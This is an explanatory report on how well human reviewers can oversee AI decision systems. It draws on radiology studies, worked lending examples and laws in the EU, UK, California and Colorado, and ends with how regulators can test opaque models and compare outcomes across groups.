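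The study is weaker evidence about systems that outmatch their reviewers, because the radiologists were better than the tool at finding clots, which mattered most. Most of the scans showed no clot, so the tool could be right 98 per cent of the time while missing 15 per cent of the clots. The radiologists' success is what we would expect from the earlier experiments when the human is the stronger partner.

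Elsewhere, the tool has outperformed radiologists on the same task. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* compared an algorithm's readings for 3,316 patients with their radiology reports, and two readers re-examined the scans to establish the truth. The algorithm missed 23 clots and raised 2 false alarms, while the reports missed 60 and contained 9 false alarms. If the hospital had let the radiologist's reading prevail in every disagreement, it would have made 69 errors instead of 25. A regulator therefore can't settle in general whether radiologists should overrule AI, because the answer varies with the tool and the hospital, and perhaps with the mix of patients.

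### When a weaker reviewer can still help

*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) explains that radiologists use the term "diagnostic complementarity" for when a doctor and an AI tool do better together than either does alone. This requires that the doctor and the tool make different mistakes, and that someone can tell whose answer to accept.

*External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* reports that, across three hospitals, the AI made 43 errors, 36 of them false alarms, while the radiologists made 29, 17 of them missed clots. Working together, they made 7. In one case the AI had mistaken lymph nodes for a clot. A radiologist who checks the location the AI flagged may recognise that kind of error quickly, and the alerts also draw attention to clots that the radiologist might have overlooked.

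Deciding whether to trust the system or the reviewer is harder when the system is better at detection. Russo's *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans* describes a study of 3,856 brain scans at Northwell in which the hospital hid the AI's alerts from the radiologists. The AI found 84.6 per cent of the aneurysms, which are weak bulges in artery walls, and the radiologists found 71.8 per cent. But the radiologists were more often right when they reported an aneurysm, and they found 30 that the AI had missed.

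The AI also reported 101 findings that were absent from the radiologists' reports, and specialists confirmed 55 of them. A reviewer who trusted only the original reading would have rejected all 101, including the 55 real aneurysms. A reviewer who looked again with an open mind might have kept most of the real ones and rejected many of the 46 false alarms. Specialists did this in the study, but the study did not test whether a busy radiologist would.

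A bank can apply the same idea by choosing which files its officers see. Suppose 120 of the better model's 200 errors fall among 500 recognisable files, such as those of applicants who have recently moved to the country and have little credit history. The model is only 76 per cent accurate in that group. The same officers, still catching 60 per cent of errors and spoiling 10 per cent of correct decisions, would correct 72 files and spoil 38. That is a net gain of 34 correct decisions, compared with a net loss of 860 when they reviewed all 10,000 files. The bank must identify the group in advance, perhaps with another AI system's help, and it will miss the 80 errors outside it.

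A weaker reviewer can also help by finding information the system lacks. For example, an officer might phone an applicant and discover that a missed payment belongs to someone with the same name. The officer doesn't need to be better than the model at predicting defaults to see that its prediction relied on the wrong person's record. Catherine Taylor lost her housing assistance because of this kind of mistake.

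This is probably the strongest argument for giving reviewers time and a telephone. It also suggests a limit on how they should use their discretion. An officer who has no new facts and merely feels that 11 per cent is too pessimistic is in the same position as the people judging hotel reviews. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's interviews believed that they were better than a machine at judging an applicant's particular circumstances, but we can't tell from their choices in the experiment whether they were right, because they had only the standard facts.

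Organisations can also give the system and the person different parts of the work. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned the parts in advance, too few to support a conclusion. In the newer analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that some division of labour was associated with better results, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the person or the system did better alone. They caution that the association may reflect other differences between the experiments.

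### How the system changes its reviewers

In practice, the share of errors that officers catch depends on what the model shows them, whereas the worked example assumes a fixed 60 per cent. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports a study in which radiologists read 60 mammograms with or without AI. In the cases where the AI failed to flag a cancer, radiologists found 71 per cent of the cancers without its output and 39 per cent with it. Eye-tracking suggested that they searched the images less thoroughly when they saw the AI's output.

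This is a fairly clear case of automation bias, because the radiologists were capable of finding many of the cancers but stopped looking. The study used images chosen so that the AI was wrong on nearly half of them, so it can't show whether the tool would help or harm in an ordinary clinic. But it shows why an operator shouldn't estimate a reviewer's catch rate by testing the reviewer without the AI. If the catch rate fell from 71 to 39 per cent, the break-even rate of wrongful overrides for a 98 per cent accurate system would fall from about 1.4 to 0.8 per cent.

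Higher accuracy makes the problem worse because errors become rarer. An officer who reads 48 files a day will encounter about one error a day if the model is 98 per cent accurate, and about one a month if it is 99.9 per cent accurate. Paul Yi, a radiologist quoted by Knowable Magazine, says that looking for occasional mistakes among mostly correct outputs requires "a whole mental rewiring". Doctors are more used to computer warnings about drug interactions, which they override about half the time.

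Changes in how often people override an AI can be hard to interpret. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans at another American health system that introduced an AI tool for lung clots. The radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots it flagged in the first year, and 12 per cent by the second. They may have learned that the tool was usually right, or they may have stopped checking properly. Over the same period, the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, with no clear change in patients' death rates. This is mildly reassuring, but death rates are too coarse a measure to show which explanation is right.

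The same study shows that a manager cannot tell from override rates alone how attentively reviewers check a tool's alerts. Radiologists who rarely hovered over the alerts to inspect them agreed with the tool on 81 per cent of the clots it flagged, the same rate as those who inspected the most alerts. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group was bypassing the tool and the second was vetting it.

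Reviewers can also trust a system too little. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* describes a trial with mammograms from nearly 55,000 women, in which radiologists were up to three times more likely to trust another human's opinion than the AI's, although the AI detected more cancers. Automation bias makes reviewers catch a smaller share of errors, while distrust makes them overturn a larger share of correct decisions. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical would probably reduce the first problem and worsen the second.

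Feedback might help with both, and EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance. In lending, though, feedback can mislead. If an officer overrides refusals for applicants to whom the model gives an 11 per cent chance of default, most of them will repay even if the model is right. The officer will see mostly repayments and conclude that the model is too strict, even though the group's default rate is above the bank's cut-off. To judge the overrides, the bank needs the default rate among all the borrowers whose refusals its officers overrode.

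Reviewers may also lose their skill over time. People keep up a skill such as judging credit by practising it, and an officer who spends years approving finished answers gets little practice. A new recruit may never acquire the skill. If the officers' catch rate fell from 60 to 30 per cent as a result, the break-even rate would halve to about 0.6 per cent, and the officers would also be less able to meet it.

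That argument is plausible, but the meta-analyses don't test it. Vaccaro and colleagues say their estimates do not establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention. Experiments usually measure people's performance with and without the system over a short period, and those people may have learned the task before they had the system. An operator could regularly give its reviewers some files without the system's answer, to keep them in practice and to check whether they can still do the job alone.

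### Blame without control

An operator may want a reviewer even if the review never changes a decision, because the operator can then hold the reviewer responsible. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied the coverage of well-known accidents involving automated systems and found that responsibility could fall on a person who had only limited control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone, according to an account of Elish's work by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

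The bank's officers could easily end up in this position. Suppose they do as well as in the example with the better model, and the bank requires their signature on every decision. They catch 120 of the model's 200 errors and sign the other 80. When one of those 80 applicants complains, the bank can say that a trained officer approved the decision, although the officer had ten minutes for the file and no way to see how the model had reached 11 per cent. The officers would also make 980 mistakes of their own by overturning correct decisions, but the bank told them to review files on which they were likely to do more harm than good.

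Elish's point means that an operator should not be able to meet its own responsibility by appointing a reviewer who cannot do the work. A reviewer who had the time and information to catch an error and didn't bother is still at fault. Green's proposal would help, because if an agency had to publish evidence about its reviewers before using a system, it would find it harder to blame them later for failing at something it knew they could not do.

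## What must a human reviewer be able to do under current law?

A bank that gives its credit officers ten minutes per file and no way to question the model may still be acting lawfully. That depends largely on where the applicant lives and when the officer becomes involved. If an officer takes part before the decision, the law may not treat it as automated, so some extra rules don't apply to the bank. After the decision, a refused applicant may have a right to have the case reviewed by a person with the authority to change the result. Some newer laws also require operators to keep competent reviewers in place whether or not anyone complains.

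### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them about as seriously, as a loan refusal does. Article 22 permits such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. Where the operator relies on a contract or on consent, Article 22(3) lets the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

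Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank can argue that it does not apply if an officer signs every refusal. On that reading, the applicant cannot use Article 22 to ask for a human reviewer. Europe's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines first adopted in 2017, under which a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. None of this appears in Article 22 itself, so a court could take a different view.

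In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made Article 22 harder to avoid. In case C-634/21, a lender had turned down an applicant after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders refused applicants with low scores in almost every instance. The Court was also worried that applicants would lack protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. An applicant could demand information from the lender, but the lender would not know how the score was produced, and the agency, which did know, would owe the applicant nothing under Article 22.

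The bank in the earlier example runs the model itself, so its position differs from SCHUFA's. But there seems to be little reason for a signature from the bank's own officer to count for more than a refusal by a separate lender. If the officers just go along with the 11 per cent, the bank is probably making automated decisions, even if it calls them something else in its procedures.

The Court did not say how closely a lender must follow a score to count as drawing "strongly" on it. A regulator would have to find out what the officers do with a file, including how long they spend on it and what else they read. Counting overrides is not enough, because inattentive reviewers can agree with a system as often as attentive ones, as the study of lung-clot alerts suggested. The Dutch data protection authority takes roughly this approach in its 2025 guidance. It directs operators to look at the people,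 technology, process and governance around a decision, and it treats time pressure and a confusing interface as threats to meaningful intervention. The European Data Protection Supervisor has published on the same subject, but it supervises only the EU's own institutions, and neither document is binding law.

Britain changed its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions have applied since February 2026. Under the act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Judging whether involvement was meaningful requires considering, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Profiling is the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics, and includes credit scoring. The act does not list what the reviewer must know or see, though ministers can make regulations about what counts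 as meaningful involvement.

The British act also makes less depend on whether a human was meaningfully involved. Unless a decision uses sensitive data such as health records, the operator generally no longer needs one of the EU's three exceptions to automate it fully. It must still tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British bank therefore has less reason to pretend that an officer decided. Applicants will probably face more fully automated refusals and fewer signed by someone who never read the file.

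### The attempt to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the change would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Commission also wanted to clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would matter to the bank because its staff could in principle read every loan application, so on a strict reading automation is never necessary for a loan.

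In the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, an early compromise draft dropped the proposal's weakening of Article 22, a change that EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* welcomed. By May 2026 much of the rewrite was back, according to *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026). The draft at that point kept the "right not to be subject" wording, which preserves the Court's view in SCHUFA that such decisions are prohibited in principle. It moved the point about contracts into a recital, which can guide interpretation but is not binding. It also tasked the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, with specifying criteria for Article 22 decisions. Barczentewicz, who had supported the Commission's reforms, regards this as handing the question back to the regulators whose strict readings prompted the reform.

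The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will begin once the Parliament has settled its own position. Until the two agree on a text, the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment apply.

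### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems for uses it lists as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring of individuals and eligibility for public benefits. The requirement applies whether decisions are solely automated or a person makes every final decision.

Article 14 applies mainly to the provider, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The design must enable a reviewer to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, watch for malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 applies to the operator, which must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This division makes sense for a bank that buys its model, because the provider controls whether the software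 has an override button, while the bank decides how many files an officer reads in a day.

These articles do not require anyone to trace a computation. An officer may know that the model is less reliable for people who have recently moved to the country, and that about 11 in 100 applicants with a score of 11 per cent would default. That officer arguably understands the system's limitations and interprets its output correctly, yet may not know why a particular applicant scored 11 per cent rather than 7. Article 14 also applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". Its requirement to be aware of automation bias is modest, because people can know about the tendency and still stop searching once the machine has given an answer.

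The duties do not yet apply to the bank. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The rules for the listed high-risk uses now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety legislation apply from 2 August 2028, according to The Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026). National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the postponed uses include employment and credit assessment. The regulation's preamble attributes the delay to the late preparation of technical standards and national supervisory arrangements, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

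The same regulation weakened the AI Act's literacy duty, which already applied to every operator. Operators used to have to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, but now they need only take measures to support its development. Until December 2027, this seems to be the AI Act's only general requirement about what a bank's credit officers know. Under GDPR guidelines, the officers must still be competent for their involvement to count.

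Workers for delivery and ride-hailing apps have stronger protection on paper. The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. People who oversee the platform's systems must have the competence, training and authority to override them, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. This protection matters because an officer with formal authority to override may never use it if each override counts against them at their next appraisal, a problem most other laws don't address.

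A platform worker can also ask for a review of such a decision, and the platform must reply in writing, with reasons, within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

### California's two tests

From 1 January 2027, businesses already using automated tools for significant decisions must comply with new rules under California's privacy law. According to the definition quoted in Taft's *Reminder* (2026), a law firm's summary, the rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

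A business whose reviewers fail any part of this test must tell people about the tool before using it, explain on request how it works, and usually let them opt out. One exception to the opt-out applies if the business offers an appeal to a qualified human. For a lender handling 10,000 applications a day, an appeal would be far cheaper than involving an officer in each decision. If 200 applicants appealed, 13 officers could give each case half an hour, compared with the 200 or more needed to read every file. The applicants who appealed would get a much more careful hearing, and the others none. (California's privacy statute exempts information that federal financial privacy law already covers, so the rules will reach fewer bank loans than their reference to financial services suggests.)

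California's other test, for employers, comes from SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, a year after vetoing a broader bill. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers discipline and dismissal but not hiring. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies primarily on the system's output must direct a human to corroborate the decision, using either the data behind the output or other information such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. The employer may not use the output for the decision if it cannot corroborate it, or if the reviewer concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

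This reviewer does not need to know how the system works. Suppose a warehouse's software flags a worker for falsifying time records. A manager could compare the records with the door log and ask the shift supervisor whether the worker was there. If the door log shows that the worker arrived on time, the employer has to drop the accusation, however well the software usually performs.

National Law Review points out that the act does not define "primarily relies". An employer could therefore escape the duty by saying that the output was one consideration among several. The drafters partly anticipated this. In proceedings over these requirements, once someone shows that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it complied.

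Enforcement is weaker than the rule. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the act, but the civil penalty is $500 per violation, less than a week's full-time pay at California's minimum wage. Prosecutors may also seek punitive damages and court orders. Employees may be able to sue for penalties on the state's behalf, but they cannot use the act to recover lost wages or damages for distress, according to another analysis in the National Law Review. A worker whom the software wrongly accused would have to seek a remedy under other employment law.

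### Colorado's definition and its limits

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, passed in May 2026 to replace an earlier AI law, has the most detailed statutory definition of a reviewer. A person who suffers an adverse outcome can request "meaningful human review" if an automated system materially influenced the decision. The reviewer must be trained and have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. They must consider the relevant primary evidence available and must not default to the system's output. They must also have access to enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of input data and the principal factors behind it. The provider need not disclose source code, model weights or other trade secrets.

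The act covers lending, jobs, housing, education and public benefits, among other things, and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It largely exempts health-care organisations subject to federal privacy law, and it treats insurers covered by a separate Colorado statute as compliant. It also lets people correct inaccurate personal data, but not opinions, predictions or scores. The refused applicant could have someone else's missed payment removed from the file but could not demand a correction of the 11 per cent estimate. To dispute it, the applicant would have to ask for a human reviewer.

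Operators must provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Without further rules, a lender might argue that reviews cost more than small loans are worth. According to the law firm Duane Morris, draft rules that Colorado's Department of Law published in August 2026 would make the operator prove that a review is unreasonable, taking account of the harm to the person, whether it is reversible, the cost, the operator's size and the value of looking at the evidence. If the harm is a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, the rules would presume that review is reasonable unless the operator showed that it was impossible or could not change the outcome. A lender with a very accurate model would presumably argue that reviews have little value because they rarely change the outcome, so the right to review could shrink as systems improve.

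The draft rules are also stricter about who may review. Where feasible, the reviewer should be someone who did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did. Managers could not steer the reviewer or retaliate. The reviewer would have to understand the subject well enough to tell which further evidence might matter, and could not use automated decision-making technology for the review. The operator would have 45 days to reply, and its reasons would have to address the person's evidence rather than restate how the tool works in general. It would have to record when the reviewer worked on the case, what they could see and why they decided as they did. These records would give an inspector better evidence of whether the reviewer paid attention than an override rate does.

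Nobody can enforce these rights for now. Only Colorado's Attorney General may enforce them, and the act creates no new right for individuals to sue. But on 27 April 2026 a federal court entered an order, agreed to by both sides in a challenge to the earlier law, that also covers the new act. The plaintiff has 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to request a preliminary injunction. As The Legal 500 describes the order, the Attorney General may not investigate or bring proceedings over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. The order does not strike down the act, but it seems to bar the state from ever enforcing it against violations that occur in that period.

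Even afterwards, Colorado may not check many reviewers. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 to implement the act in its first budget year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one full-time employee's time. Until 2030, the Attorney General must also usually give an operator 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if the operator can fix it.

### How the standards compare

| Law | What the reviewer must understand | What they must see | What authority they need | If the operator falls short |
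|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Enough to be competent, under official guidelines | All relevant data, under the guidelines | Power to change the decision, under the guidelines | The decision counts as solely automated and needs one of three exceptions |
| EU AI Act (credit and hiring from 2 December 2027) | The system's capacities and limitations, and how to interpret its output | Instructions and suitable tools from the provider | Power to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system | Regulators can fine the provider or operator |
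| Platform Work Directive (national laws due 2 December 2026) | Whatever the role requires | Not specified | Power to override, with protection from dismissal | The platform must correct or compensate for decisions that infringe workers' rights |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | The decision counts as solely automated, and safeguards apply |
| California privacy rules (from 1 January 2027) | How to interpret and use the output | The output and other relevant information | Power to make or change the decision | Rules on notice, access and opting out apply |
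| California SB 947 (from 1 July 2027) | Not specified | The data behind the output, or other supporting evidence | A finding that the output is wrong bars its use | The employer may not use the output |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (from 1 January 2027) | Intended use, limitations, types of input and principal factors | Available primary evidence | Power to approve, modify or override | The Attorney General can sue, once the court order allows |

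The laws agree most closely on the reviewer's authority, probably because it is the easiest requirement to write into a job description. They differ most in what happens when a reviewer does not meet the requirements. Under the GDPR, the British act and California's privacy rules, the operator must then follow the rules for automated decisions, as if no human had been involved. The AI Act and the Colorado act treat the failure as a violation that a public authority may punish, but neither entitles a loan applicant, for example, to the loan or even to a new decision. Only SB 947 bars an employer from using the output in the individual case if nobody can vouch for it.

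### What counts as understanding an output

Several of these laws require a reviewer to understand or interpret the output, but none defines how fully. This matters for Colorado's "principal factors" if, for example, the bank replaces its one-page scorecard with a model too complex for anyone to trace.

On a strict reading, the officer must know which facts about the applicant produced the figure of 11 per cent, and how. Nobody can explain the new model's estimates in this way, so no review of its refusals could be meaningful, and the bank would have to go back to the scorecard or stop lending on the model's advice. Some people would welcome this, and applicants would lose little if the scorecard predicted almost as well. But if the scorecard were much less accurate, the law would have banned the better model without any legislator voting for a ban.

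On a loose reading, the officer needs only a general idea of what the model does, namely that it estimates the risk of default, that income and payment history matter most, and that anything above 8 per cent means refusal. A bank could teach this in an afternoon. The officer could then recite the main factors, look at the 11 per cent and sign, without having learned anything that might reveal a mistake. Colorado's wording leaves room for this, because a reviewer can have the required access to sufficient information without understanding it.

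Regulators will probably settle on something in between, such as a short list of the factors that weighed most heavily for this applicant. Software can generate such lists, but they may not accurately describe what a complex model did. A list could still help the officer decide what to check. An officer who sees "missed payment in March" at the top can ask whether the payment was the applicant's. If the list is wrong, the officer will check the wrong facts and sign with more confidence than they would have had without it.

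A reviewer who understands a system perfectly may still fail to review its decisions properly. An officer could follow the old scorecard completely and still approve 48 of its refusals a day without opening a file. Colorado's rule against defaulting to the output and California's requirement to analyse other relevant information are therefore at least as important as the parts about understanding. Both concern what the reviewer does, so an officer can comply with them even when nobody can follow the system.

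### Corroboration from independent evidence

SB 947 goes furthest in this direction by requiring employers to corroborate a system's output rather than understand how the system produced it. The manager with the door log can use it to check an accusation without tracing the software's reasoning. An opaque system remains lawful, but the employer may act on its output only if other evidence supports it. A signature alone should not be enough, since the employer must be able to show what the corroboration was. The AI Act has a narrower version of this requirement. If a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other bodily features, two competent people must normally verify the match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

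Corroboration helps more when the evidence rarely supports false accusations. Suppose the warehouse's software accuses 1,000 workers and is right about 900 of them. Independent evidence, such as door logs and interviews, backs up 80 per cent of the true accusations and 10 per cent of the false ones. If the employer dismisses only the workers whose accusations are backed up, it dismisses 720 guilty workers and 10 innocent ones. The check reduces the share of mistaken dismissals from one in ten to about one in 73.

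If p is the chance that the evidence supports a true accusation and q is the chance that it supports a false one, corroboration multiplies the odds that the accusation is true by p/q. Here it multiplies odds of 9 to 1 by 8, giving 72 to 1. If p and q are equal, the odds stay the same however carefully the reviewer works.

The main weakness of the enacted text is that it lets the reviewer corroborate a decision with the same data that produced the output. If a faulty scanner recorded a worker as absent, a manager who rereads the scanner's records will find the same absence. Rereading can expose only mistakes in how the software used the data, such as counting approved leave as absence. An earlier version of the bill, according to Allwork.Space, would also have required the reviewer to "independently investigate", but those words are not in the final act.

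Evidence that looks separate from the software's score may not be. The act allows witness interviews to include online customer reviews, but the software may have calculated a driver's poor score from those same reviews. A supervisor's evaluation is little better if the supervisor wrote it after seeing the score. A manager who searches a long personnel file until something supports dismissal will usually succeed, whether or not the accusation is true, which pushes q up towards p.

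Requiring genuine corroboration also means that some correct outputs are not acted on. In the warehouse example, 180 workers who did falsify their records keep their jobs because nobody can confirm it. Wrongful dismissals fall from 100 to 10, but total wrong outcomes rise from 100 to 190. The rule is worthwhile only if dismissing an innocent worker is more than twice as bad as keeping a guilty one. Most people would probably agree that it is. The same judgment is less obvious for a system that warns of dangerous drivers or abused children, where failing to act on a correct warning could be disastrous.

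Loans raise a harder problem because the officer cannot yet look up whether the applicant will repay. The officer can corroborate the income and the missed payment, and can have the model run again if either is wrong. Colorado's draft rules provide for something similar when a request suggests that a tool has malfunctioned. But once the inputs are right, the only evidence that 11 per cent is a sound estimate is the model's record with other people. If that record counted as corroboration, the outputs of every well-tested system would already be corroborated, and the requirement would mean nothing. Otherwise, a lender under a rule like SB 947 could hardly use forecasts at all.

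A reviewer can sometimes corroborate the output of a much more capable system. Software might search a million transactions and find a pattern of false expense claims that no accountant would have noticed, and an accountant could then confirm it by asking for six receipts. Corroboration works well whenever an answer is hard to find but easy to check. It fails when the system is right for reasons that leave no evidence a person could look up, and an employer that obeyed SB 947 would have to discard those correct outputs along with the mistakes.

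## How can a regulator supervise a system it cannot follow?

An accountant can confirm that one expense claim is false by checking six receipts, but a bank's supervisor has to judge a model that handles 10,000 applications a day and that the bank may have bought from another company. The supervisor can examine the model's reasoning, test its behaviour, or restrict what the bank may use it for. These methods require different kinds of knowledge, and some lose much more of their effectiveness than others when the model is more capable than the supervisor.

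### Examining the reasoning

To examine a model's reasoning, an inspector needs access to the model and enough expertise to interpret it. This is easy with the one-page scorecard. The inspector might notice that it subtracts points for living in certain postcodes, and ask the bank to justify that. If nobody can trace the model's reasoning, the inspector can still read the paperwork about the model, but cannot judge from it whether the reasoning is sound.

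The EU's AI Act relies heavily on paperwork, and providers do much of the checking. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must assess whether the system meets the act's requirements. For credit scoring and hiring, the rule as adopted in 2024, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 43*, involves no outside body. Under the procedure, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and checks its design process and its monitoring of the product after sale.

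An honest provider may well do this better than an inspector, because it knows the system. But it must also decide what the act's general wording requires. Official technical standards should settle much of that, and a provider that follows them is legally presumed to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

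*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) explains that national market surveillance authorities check systems already on the market. They can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. For a bank's credit model, this authority is normally the financial supervisor. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, the supervisor can get full access to the provider's documentation and its training and testing data when it needs them for its work. It can see the source code only if that is necessary to assess compliance, and only after tests and documents have proved insufficient.

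An inspector may learn more from a model's training data than from its source code. The inspector could find a programming error in the code, such as applicants being matched to the wrong records, but what a complex model has learned is in its weights. If the training data includes hardly any recent migrants, the inspector has good reason to doubt the model's estimates for them, even without following its calculations.

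The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) also requires high-risk systems to automatically log events during use. Providers and operators must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. A good log might show which version of the model scored an applicant at 11 per cent, and that an officer approved the refusal forty seconds later. This wouldn't explain the score, but it would help the supervisor judge how carefully the officer reviewed the case. However, the act prescribes the contents of logs in detail only for systems that identify people remotely by their bodily features, so a credit system's log might not show how long the officer took.

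These rules may not apply to many models for years. The high-risk duties start to apply to credit scoring in December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that they will cover systems already in use only if their design changes significantly after that date. A private bank that installs a model in November 2027 could therefore keep it outside the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design.

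### What 3,000 clean trials prove

A supervisor can test a system's behaviour without knowing how it works. It needs realistic cases and some way to recognise a wrong answer. Suppose the supervisor tests a bank's system with 3,000 loan applications it has written, whose correct results follow from the bank's own lending rules, and the system gets every one right.

If the system fails on each case independently with probability p, its chance of passing all 3,000 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. A system that fails once in every thousand cases would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing. At 95 per cent confidence, the supervisor can therefore rule out only failure rates above about 0.1 per cent. At that rate, the bank would make about 1,000 wrong decisions every 100 days, out of a million.

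Roughly, n trials without a failure rule out failure rates above 3/n. To rule out a rate above one in a million, the supervisor would need about three million clean trials. An overall result is also weak evidence about small groups. If only 60 of the 3,000 test applicants were recent migrants, a perfect record would still be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 5 per cent among them.

Testing is still useful. A lender might reasonably accept one error in a thousand, since its officers probably make more, though the same rate would be alarming in software that sets drug doses. Three million trials also take little computing time for a model that scores an application in milliseconds.

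Testing a system requires correct answers to compare its output against, and these are harder to obtain than trials. When the system is better at the task than any examiner, nobody can mark its work, so the regulator has to wait for events to show whether the system was right.

### What refused applicants never show

A supervisor can check a lending model's predictions only for people who received loans, because refused applicants never have the chance to repay. Suppose 10,000 people apply. The bank lends to 7,000, and 280 of them default, which is the 4 per cent that the model predicted. It refuses the other 3,000, whose average predicted risk is 15 per cent. If the model is right, about 450 of those refused would have defaulted. If it is badly wrong about them, perhaps only 150 would have, which is an average risk of 5 per cent and well below the bank's cut-off of 8 per cent. The repayment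 records of the 7,000 borrowers are the same in both cases, so the supervisor cannot tell from those records whether the bank is turning away thousands of people it should accept.

The bank could find out by lending to 300 refused applicants chosen at random. It should see about 45 defaults if the model is right and about 15 if the true average is 5 per cent, a difference too large to put down to chance. The experiment would cost the bank money and leave some of the 300 with debts they cannot pay.

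The supervisor can get a partial answer more cheaply by looking at borrowers who only just qualified. If those with predicted risks of 7 to 8 per cent default only 4 per cent of the time, the model probably also overestimates the risk for people slightly above the cut-off, though this is weak evidence about anyone scored at 20 per cent. Refused applicants' records with other lenders are less reliable evidence, because the people who found another loan may be unusual and a higher interest rate may itself have caused some of their defaults.

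The same thing happens wherever a decision based on a prediction prevents anyone from checking that prediction. An employer never sees how rejected candidates would have performed, and a court that detains a defendant cannot learn whether that person would have reoffended if released.

### Comparing groups

A regulator can also compare a system's results for different groups. The news organisation ProPublica did this with COMPAS, the reoffending tool, although the tool's formula was secret. Rost recounts that ProPublica found the tool was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag Black defendants as high-risk. An audit like this needs people's scores, their group and what they went on to do.

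Supervision also requires deciding which differences between groups matter. Suppose a tool assesses two groups of 1,000 defendants, and reoffending is more common in one group than in the other.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Defendants the tool flags | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged defendants who reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged defendants who do not | 200 | 80 |
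| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 40% | 10% |

In both groups, 60 per cent of the people flagged go on to reoffend, and the tool catches 60 per cent of reoffenders. Yet someone who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in the other group. When the groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool cannot make all three measures equal. A regulator has to decide which inequality the law should forbid, and understanding the software would not settle that. It should also ask where the outcome data come from, since arrest records reflect where the police look as well as who commits crimes.

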